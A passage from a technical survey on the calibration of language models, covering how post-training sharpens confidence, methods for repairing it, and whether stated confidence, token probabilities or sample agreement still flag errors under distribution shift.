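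An operator who controls the settings can prevent this failure by recalibrating whenever the settings change. This needs no labels for the new inputs if the old labeled questions are still available and representative. If the settings might change without notice, the operator can calibrate under every combination and use the most cautious cut-off. In the audit, this brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case but made the sets larger.

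## What does post-training do to a language model's calibration?

A monitor compares a model with its baseline, and a language model's baseline depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. This usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses, and continues with reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Post-training often raises a model's confidence more than it raises its accuracy, and that confidence may then barely change under new conditions.

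### Calibrated before, overconfident after

Pretraining encourages calibration. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next word, and, like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether this calibration carries over to answering questions. They gave multiple-choice questions with lettered options to pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and used the probability a model assigned to each letter as its confidence in that answer. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

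The result depended on the format of the questions. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even the largest model chose it too rarely, and accuracy and calibration got worse. So a small change in format can worsen the calibration of a model that has had no post-training.

Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available pretrained models, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy was only slightly better than chance at every size, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell as the models grew, because the larger models were less confident in their poor answers.

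Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on an assistant they had trained from the same base models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The assistant looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways this adjustment could not repair.

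OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known example of post-training making calibration worse. On part of MMLU, the pretrained model's confidence generally matched how often it was right, but the post-trained model's matched much less closely. The report compares the model only before and after all of post-training, so the result doesn't show whether instruction tuning or RLHF caused the change.

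### Does instruction tuning or RLHF do the damage?

Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of instruction tuning and RLHF, using LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. They tuned it on instructions from either Alpaca, which another language model had written, or OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, more so with Alpaca than with OpenAssistant, and the harm usually grew with each pass through the data. When they then applied RLHF to the model tuned on Alpaca, calibration did not get significantly worse.

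This doesn't show that RLHF is harmless to calibration. To save computing power, RLHF was applied here to only a small set of added parameters. The same technique had limited the damage from instruction tuning, so RLHF on all the parameters might have done more harm.

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) started from the same LLaMA-7B and got a different result. They compared RLHF with their own method, SuperHF, which samples several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model on it with supervised learning. Both methods penalize the model for moving too far from the starting model. The table shows the mean squared distance between each model's calibration curve on MMLU and a perfect one, which is not comparable with ECE.

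| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, pretrained only | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Mukobi and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced calibration error from 0.0212 to 0.0081. RLHF made the pretrained model slightly better calibrated and the instruction-tuned one slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning had the opposite effect. The difference may be due to the data, since Mukobi and colleagues used about 12,000 instructions from a different collection. The training data and the amount of training seem to affect calibration more than the training stage does.

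Even a clear improvement in ECE can be misleading. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares versions of Llama3-8B before and after reinforcement learning, using the confidence that the model states in its response. On school mathematics problems worked through step by step, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 98% before training and over 99% after, so calibration improved only because the model solved more problems. Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51 before training and 0.52 after.

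*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024), however, reports no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning models that handle both images and text. All of these results come from models now several generations old.

### How rewards concentrate probability

RLHF usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Mukobi and colleagues write out the distribution that does this best:

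$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

Here $p_0(x)$ is the starting model's probability for response $x$, $R(x)$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses $a$ and $b$, it follows that

$$\log\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose these are the only two responses, the starting model gives $a$ a probability of 60%, the reward for $a$ is higher by 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then adds 3 to the log-odds of $a$, which raises its probability to 97%. The formula has no term for how often $a$ is correct. A modest difference in reward is enough to produce near-certainty, and a weaker penalty makes the effect stronger.

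If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a model that matched their preferences would favor it 70 to 30, but trained models typically favor it much more strongly. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. It also happens with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

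They describe poor calibration after such training as a universal issue, but their experiments can't establish that. They chose their four models partly for their poor calibration, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent.

The formula may also explain why a single temperature worked for Kadavath and colleagues. Suppose the reward favors answers to which the model already gave high probability, so that the difference in reward is $c$ times the original log-odds. Training then multiplies every log-odds by $1 + c/\beta$. If $c/\beta$ is 1.5, the factor is 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 reverses the change exactly. If the differences in reward are not proportional to the original log-odds, no single temperature will restore them all.

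### Why the alarm gets quieter

For example, a pretrained model might have log-odds of 3 for its chosen answer to a two-option question. A distribution shift then makes the question harder and reduces the log-odds to 2. The table shows the model's confidence with and without post-training that multiplies log-odds by 2.5.

| | Pretrained model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the shift | 0.953 | 0.9994 |
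| Confidence after the shift | 0.881 | 0.9933 |
| Fall in confidence | 0.072 | 0.006 |

After post-training, the same shift lowers confidence by less than a tenth as much as it did before. A rule that sends answers with confidence below 0.95 to human review would have flagged the answer to the harder question before post-training, but not after.

In this case the original log-odds can be recovered, because dividing the trained model's 7.5 and 5 by 2.5 gives back 3 and 2. An operator who doesn't know the temperature could instead set the threshold at a low percentile of the model's confidence on familiar questions. With two options, multiplying the log-odds by 2.5 doesn't change which answers the model is least sure of, so this threshold would flag the same answers as before.

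One temperature isn't enough if training sharpened the model's confidence more on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose it multiplied log-odds by 2.5 on familiar questions but by 4 on the harder ones. The harder question then has log-odds of 8, and dividing by 2.5 gives 3.2, or a confidence of 0.961. That is higher than the 0.953 on the familiar question, so the shift would appear to have made the model more certain.

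Confidence scores can also lose information that no correction to the scores can restore. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A confidence of exactly 1.0 corresponds to infinite log-odds, which stay infinite when divided by any temperature. The paper's recalibration method brought average ECE below 5% on most benchmarks. But a correction that uses only the score must give every answer at exactly 1.0 the same new confidence, so it can't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones.

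Even a perfect repair restores only the confidence the model would have had without the sharpening. If the model is right 70% of the time on the harder questions, a restored confidence of 0.881 is still much too high.

### Newer models

Developers publish little about the calibration of current models. OpenAI measured it for GPT-4, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards they checked for nine later model families, whose releases include GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

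The most useful recent measurements come from smaller models. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The starting models had already learned to state their confidence in a fixed format.

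The table compares the 7-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, TriviaQA of trivia, and SimpleQA of short factual questions that this model nearly always gets wrong. The last two columns show accuracy plus ECE, which equals the model's mean confidence if it was overconfident at every confidence level.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Implied confidence before | Implied confidence after |
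|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 76.1% | 78.9% | 0.208 | 0.211 | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| GPQA | 35.7% | 38.6% | 0.419 | 0.609 | 77.6% | 99.5% |
| TriviaQA | 62.9% | 64.5% | 0.276 | 0.317 | 90.5% | 96.2% |
| SimpleQA | 5.1% | 4.9% | 0.720 | 0.789 | 77.1% | 83.8% |

Training hardly changed ECE on mathematics, so a developer who tested only on mathematics would have seen no problem. Calibration worsened on other kinds of questions. Accuracy on GPQA was about 40 points lower than on mathematics, both before and after training. The starting model's confidence was also about 19 points lower on GPQA, but the trained model's was only half a point lower. This is much like the two-option example, except that the effect was weaker on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. After training, the larger model's implied confidence was above 99% on all four tests.

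RLVR doesn't reward or penalize the model for the confidence it states, so nothing in the training keeps that confidence calibrated. After RLVR, the model's stated confidence was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.64 to 0.50 on mathematics and from 0.58 to 0.50 on GPQA. Temperature scaling can't fix this because it keeps confidence scores in the same order.

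The way developers score their models may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues, point out that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model's chance of being right was above 50%.

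How often a model guesses doesn't measure its confidence. A model that answers every question is perfectly calibrated on its wild guesses if it reports 10% confidence in them and gets a tenth of them right. Another model might decline most of the questions it can't answer and still be badly overconfident about the rest.

### Do repairs survive a shift?

Developers can also train a model specifically to be calibrated, but the calibration has to hold on questions unlike those used in that training. In an early test, Kadavath and colleagues used only trivia questions to train models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia but often poorly calibrated on other tasks, usually because they were too low. When asked to supply the last word of a passage, the models predicted a low chance of success for almost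 every passage. An operator would have taken these predictions for a warning, although they mostly reflected an unfamiliar task.

Xiao and colleagues propose calibration-aware fine-tuning, which further trains an already post-trained model on questions and answers from the relevant field. They used 3,000 multiple-choice questions from three collections. On other questions from the same collections, ECE fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07. It also fell on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that was not in the training data, but this was a mild shift. The questions had the same format and were easier, so even models without the extra training had a lower ECE on them.

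Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used a harder test in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They repaired the same four models using Alpaca's general instructions, then tested them on multiple-choice exams. They also introduced CALM, which solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to train the model to give the right answers. The outer problem, which doesn't require correct answers, is to adjust how strongly the training loss scales the model's raw scores so that its probabilities on a separate set of inputs are as evenly spread as possible.

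The table shows ECE after the shift in both studies.

| Model | 2025 test: no repair | Temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 2026 test: no repair | Temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (Tulu version) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.181 | 0.088 |
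| Mistral | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.204 | 0.082 |

A single temperature improved calibration for all four models in the 2025 test, but in the 2026 test it improved calibration for two and worsened it for the other two. So a temperature fitted on one kind of text can worsen calibration on another.

Calibration-aware fine-tuning did much worse in the later study, and distribution shift can't fully explain why. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested models on the same kind of question, the method's ECE was about 0.24 on all four models, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 in the original paper. The two papers share four authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to be the reason. The method is probably sensitive to training details, which makes it hard to rely on.

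CALM lowered ECE on all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied noticeably when Jin and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. On free-form questions, when the training and test collections differed, the average calibration error fell only from 0.085 to 0.067. CALM works by lowering confidence, which suits overconfident models but could worsen the calibration of an underconfident one.

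Another approach is to reward calibration during reinforcement learning itself. If a model states confidence $p$ and its true chance of being right is $q$, a penalty equal to the Brier score averages

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model states $p = q$. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR, which adds this penalty to the reward for correct answers. Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

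Finlay and colleagues extended this idea in CALIBER. Their models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training compares the first with the share of correct answers among several attempts at the same question, and the second with whether that answer was right. Finlay and colleagues trained only on mathematics, reran RLCR under the same conditions, and measured ECE with the final confidence.

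| Test | 7B: RLVR | RLCR | CALIBER | 30B: RLVR | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

Much of the improvement carried over to other subjects, which is the best evidence so far that training can produce calibration that persists under distribution shift. The mathematics figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same questions to choose which version of each model to report. They made no further choices for the other three tests.

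The repair was weakest on SimpleQA, where a warning would have been most useful because the larger CALIBER model was right only about 5% of the time. Its ECE there was still 0.40. Better calibration also didn't always make the model's confidence more useful for finding errors. On GPQA, the smaller CALIBER model's AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585, while the larger model's rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

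Reinforcement learning can improve calibration without using correct answers. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a method that ranks a model's responses by the model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, and rewards the higher-ranked ones. The paper reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

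### A worse baseline is not a warning

Any overconfidence that post-training causes is already present when a model is released. An operator who compared a new assistant's ECE with the pretrained model's might therefore get an alarm immediately, even though neither the assistant nor its inputs had changed since release. A monitor should compare the assistant's ECE with its own earlier ECE on the same labeled questions, and the operator should measure that baseline again after every update. Otherwise the operator could mistake a new version's sharper probabilities for a distribution shift.

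The training that damages calibration can also make a model behave better. Pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but much better after RLHF. In the experiment by Finlay and colleagues, RLVR raised the smaller model's accuracy on three of the four tests while its ECE rose on all four. Some fine-tuning does make models behave badly, but a rise in ECE during post-training doesn't distinguish it from fine-tuning that helps.

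## Do stated confidence and token probabilities respond to shift in the same way?

Post-training tends to push a language model's token probabilities towards 0 and 1, so an alternative is to ask the model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) reported that, for models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Later results are more mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites two studies from 2024: Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better than stated confidence for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was better than stated confidence.

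An operator who wants a warning needs to know which signal, stated confidence or token probabilities, falls when the questions get harder or the evidence gets weaker. Few studies have measured both under the same change, and the answer depends partly on how they measured them.

### How to obtain each signal

Stated confidence is the simplest measure. An evaluator prompts the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct, then uses software to read the number from the reply. This works with any model that returns text.

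Token-probability confidence requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't give. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each. Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, but products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean:

$$c_{\text{token}} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n} = 0.36^{1/3} \approx 0.71.$$

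For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probability of the chosen letter and divide it by the total probability of all the answer letters. Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. A model that splits its probability between "America" and "the United States" gives each a low score, even if both are correct.

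In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues proposed a way around this called P(True). They give the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Like stated confidence, this token probability concerns a judgment of the answer, not the choice of words.

An operator can measure agreement among samples without token probabilities or a stated confidence, but must generate extra replies. The operator asks the same question several more times, with some randomness in the sampling, and counts how many replies match the original answer. If seven out of ten match, the answer's score is 0.7. Tian and colleagues also estimated the model's probabilities by sampling, so their result doesn't directly compare stated confidence with token probabilities.

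### One answer can have several token scores

Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison depends on the measurement. They gave five open models questions from four collections, for 20 combinations in all. Each model gave an answer and a stated confidence. They then kept both of these and the correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's token score after different prompts.

The average token score was 0.15 when the answer was scored after the bare question and 0.73 when it was scored after the prompt that had produced it, which also asked for a confidence. The token score's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.70 in both cases. So stated confidence was better at finding errors when the token score came from the bare question, and token probabilities were better when it came from the original prompt, although the answers were the same. The signal with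 the lower ECE also changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction, and it appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

A fair comparison also has to score the same answer with both signals. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital and states a confidence of 0.8. If the evaluator computes the token score for the reference answer, "Canberra", the score will probably be low. Token probabilities will then seem to have flagged the error, even though the model may have given "Sydney" a high probability. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answers, the average token score after the confidence prompt fell by 0.46, and the difference in ECE between the two signals changed by 0.22. After the bare question, both changes were about 0.05.

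These results matter for monitoring because operators often edit their prompts. A new instruction can move token confidence far more than most shifts in the data would, so a threshold set under the old prompt may no longer be valid. The problem was smaller when models chose a letter from a list. The AUROC difference between the signals then changed by only 0.04 on average, and the better signal stayed the same. None of the models reasoned before answering, so the size of the effect may differ in models that do.

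### What is behind a stated number?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that token probabilities explained little of the variance in the confidence stated by Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 4.9% of the variance in the confidence stated in the same run. In a second run, in which the model rated its earlier answers, six measures of token probability together explained 10.0%. These results suggest that the model does not simply convert its token probabilities into words, so the two signals need not respond to shift together.

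Stated confidence is itself unstable, because the ratings from the two runs, which used differently arranged prompts, shared only 40% of their variance. That is still far more than the 4.9% that token probabilities explained. Both signals were moderately good at finding errors on these trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.75 for token probabilities and 0.71 for stated confidence, so each seems to contain some information that the other lacks.

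Kumaran and colleagues also intervened inside the model to find where the stated number comes from. They took the internal activity at the line break just after the model's answer to one question and copied it to the same point in another question. When the activity came from a question with low stated confidence, the model stated lower confidence in the second answer, even though the text of that question and answer was the same. Interventions just before the answer, at the point that determines its first token, had no such effect. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer automatically after writing it and retrieves the result when asked for its confidence.

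This evaluation can be poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Kim and Kang gave models either the correct answer or a plausible wrong answer from another model, and asked for their confidence in it. On average, the models' confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. On trivia questions, their confidence was also 0.11 higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for an alternative correct form, perhaps because the standard form was closer to what they would have written themselves.

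Stated confidence is also coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence values across the whole collection, and more than half of its answers were given exactly 95%. An operator who wanted 98% accuracy on the answers the system kept would have had to reject 39.7% of all answers, because the next lower threshold rejected 23.6% and reached only 97.9% accuracy.

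Coarse scores can also mislead researchers who compare signals. Researchers often summarize a signal by the area under its accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers as the system rejects more of the least confident ones. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system has rejected everything. Suppose 80% of answers share the top score and are 70% accurate. Once the system has rejected the other 20%, accuracy stays at 70% until it rejects all the rest, because no threshold can separate them. But some evaluators draw a straight line from 70% up to 100%, which overstates the area by 0.12.

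| Signal (Qwen3-32B, four classification tasks) | Area with straight lines | Area with steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence for two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average stated confidence over samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement goes from first place to last, while token probabilities, which take many different values, aren't affected. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps.

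### Video questions with fewer frames

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured both stated confidence and token probabilities as a model saw fewer video frames. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with only 6. The two measures came from separate prompts, so the model's accuracy differs between them.

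| | Accuracy, 18 frames | Accuracy, 6 frames | Mean confidence, 18 frames | Mean confidence, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 76.4% | 72.6% | 83.2% | 80.4% |
| Token probability | 82.4% | 81.3% | 87.1% | 87.6% |

Ortiz concludes that neither signal fell enough, because median stated confidence stayed at 0.9 and token confidence rose slightly even though two-thirds of the frames were missing. This is a failure if an operator wants to use confidence to detect that a camera is losing frames.

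Calibration, though, depends on how confidence compares with accuracy, and accuracy hardly fell either. Many of the questions could evidently be answered from six frames. Stated confidence dropped by 2.8 points and accuracy by 3.8, so the overconfidence gap widened by only about a point. The median stayed the same partly because the scores were coarse. The share of answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 fell from 64% to 55%, and the median could not move until that share fell below half.

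A threshold on stated confidence also kept working. When the system answered only if its confidence was above about 0.71, its error rate was 9.4% with 18 frames and 9.3% with 6. The rate held steady because the system answered only 54% of the questions with 6 frames, down from 64% with 18. Ortiz illustrates the failure with a question about two dogs, which the model answered correctly with all the frames, at confidence 1.00, and wrongly with six, at 0.70. But the threshold would have withheld the wrong answer.

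Token probabilities tracked the drop in accuracy less closely than stated confidence did in two further tests, where the model saw six frames from only the first or only the second half of each video. With the token prompt, accuracy fell by 5.1 and 3.7 points, but mean token confidence fell by 1.0 point in the first test and rose by 0.1 in the second. With the prompt that asked for stated confidence, accuracy and confidence both fell by about two points. The differences are small for 300 questions and one model, so they only suggest that stated confidence responded better here.

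### Harder questions

A larger drop in accuracy gives a clearer test. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, measured the stated confidence of 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists have long observed in people and call the hard-easy effect.

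Michael and colleagues invented a task called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual chance.

| Permitted error | Mean stated confidence | Actual chance of being right | Overconfidence gap |
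|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |

Between the easiest and the hardest version, the models' chance of being right fell by 82 points, but their stated confidence fell by only 46, about 56% as much. An operator who assumed that accuracy had fallen by the same amount as confidence would have greatly underestimated the drop in accuracy.

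The models varied widely around this average. Michael and colleagues fitted a line to measure how much each model's overconfidence grew as questions got harder. The slope would be about 0 if confidence tracked difficulty perfectly and about 1 if it did not change with difficulty. It was 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, an older model whose stated confidence barely changed. The average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Some of the reasoning models had apparently memorized the life tables, which may have helped them, but the hard-easy effect remained when the researchers excluded answers that showed signs of memorization.

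LifeEval is also a relatively easy test of calibration, because each question states how precise the guess must be. On ordinary questions, a model has to infer the difficulty. GPT-4o answered 97% of science questions correctly, and its mean stated confidence was 92%. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, its accuracy dropped to 36%, but its mean stated confidence only fell to 86%.

The study compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities were usually higher, and their calibration error was similar or slightly worse. The comparison somewhat disadvantages token probabilities because the models reasoned in writing before they answered. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer is C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

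Training a model to state calibrated confidence doesn't necessarily solve this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the method from the previous section that penalizes miscalibrated confidence. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder collection of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

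They trace the problem to the values the model states before this training. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward, the push on that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

During reinforcement learning, a model that states a confidence of 0.3 only once in a thousand answers gets almost no training signal towards that value, even when 0.3 would be right. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on examples with evenly spread confidence values before reinforcement learning. This improved calibration and discrimination with all five methods they tried.

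### When confidence no longer finds the errors

Stated confidence that falls too little can still rank answers correctly. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a shift where the ranking failed too. They tested a system that looks up medical literature only when a model's confidence is low, and compared ordinary licensing-exam questions with ten-option specialist questions.

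For Qwen2.5-32B, the main confidence measure was the difference in token probability between the model's first and second choices. Its AUROC was 0.78 on the licensing exam, where the model was right 72% of the time, and 0.51 on the specialist questions, where it was right only 15% of the time. Looking up literature for every specialist question raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. No confidence threshold did better, because low confidence didn't identify the questions on which the model needed help.

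She and colleagues tested five signals on 200 of the specialist questions. Stated confidence and three measures of token probability each had an AUROC of about 0.39, which would mean that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Agreement among five samples scored 0.52. The low figures are uncertain because only about 30 of the 200 answers were right, which makes the standard error nearly 0.06. Another table in the paper also lists one of the token measures at 0.45, so it is safer to conclude that these signals did no better than chance than to conclude that they did worse.

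Part of this failure was probably unavoidable. Random guessing among ten options gives the right answer 10% of the time. If the model knew the answers to about 5% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would get roughly the observed 15%, and almost two-thirds of its right answers would be luck. No signal can reliably rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones, so even one that always ranked known answers first would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

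Luck explains less for the newer models that She and colleagues tested, which had more knowledge. For these models, the researchers measured only stated confidence, on 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Licensing exam: accuracy | AUROC | Specialist questions: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
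| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

Discrimination clearly fell for the first three models. It had little room to fall for the other two, because their stated confidence already barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the easier exam. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's AUROC on that exam is imprecise, though, because the model made only eight mistakes.

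She and her colleagues describe these results as a loss of calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. It also can't show whether average confidence fell on the specialist questions. If average confidence did fall, an operator might still have noticed that something had changed, but would not have known which answers to distrust. Recalibration couldn't have helped identify those answers. The best correction they tried raised the AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507.

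### Agreement in new languages and subjects

Agreement among samples did better in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026), which tested nine reasoning models on five collections of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. With 100 samples per question, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for token probabilities and 0.64 for stated confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues had found agreement to be the weakest signal in their classification tasks, but they used only four samples. How well agreement works appears to depend on the task and the number of samples.

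Generating a hundred replies to every question is too expensive for most uses, so Zollo and colleagues developed a method called BASC that needs only one reply to each new question. To set it up, the model answers each of a few hundred practice questions twice, and software records whether the two answers match. A single match is weak evidence about one question, so BASC uses the match rate among practice answers with similar token scores. For example, if only 60% of the pairs match when the token score is near 0.9, BASC converts a score of 0.9 to 0.6. The method never uses the correct answers, so it calibrates confidence to agreement and relies on agreement being close to accuracy.

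One version converts the token score, as in this example. The other first learns a new score from the model's internal activity and then converts that. Zollo and colleagues fitted both versions on one kind of question and tested them on another, for example fitting on some languages and testing on others. The table shows ECE.

| Change between fitting and testing | Token probability | Stated confidence | BASC, token score | BASC, learned score | Agreement, 100 samples |
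|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | 0.135 | 0.175 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.045 |
| Other mathematics collection | 0.101 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| Other general-knowledge or science collection | 0.290 | 0.398 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.141 |

Only the two BASC columns show the effect of a shift, because only those scores were fitted to the practice questions. Changing those questions can't affect the raw token probabilities, the stated confidence or the 100-sample agreement. On mathematics, the converted token score had an ECE of 0.045 when practice and test questions came from the same collection and 0.140 when they didn't, which is worse than the uncorrected token probabilities. The learned score's ECE rose less, from 0.046 to 0.095.

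The raw signals are still informative about difficulty. But across all combinations of models and collections, the calibration error of both token probabilities and stated confidence grew substantially as accuracy fell, so neither signal dropped enough on harder material. Stated confidence had the larger average error, which is the reverse of the 2023 result, though the models and the way of measuring the token score were different.

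Agreement between a model's answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, because the answers still match. This is how She and colleagues explain agreement's near-chance AUROC on the specialist medical questions, and Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that BASC would inherit the same errors.

### Could disagreement between the signals be a warning?

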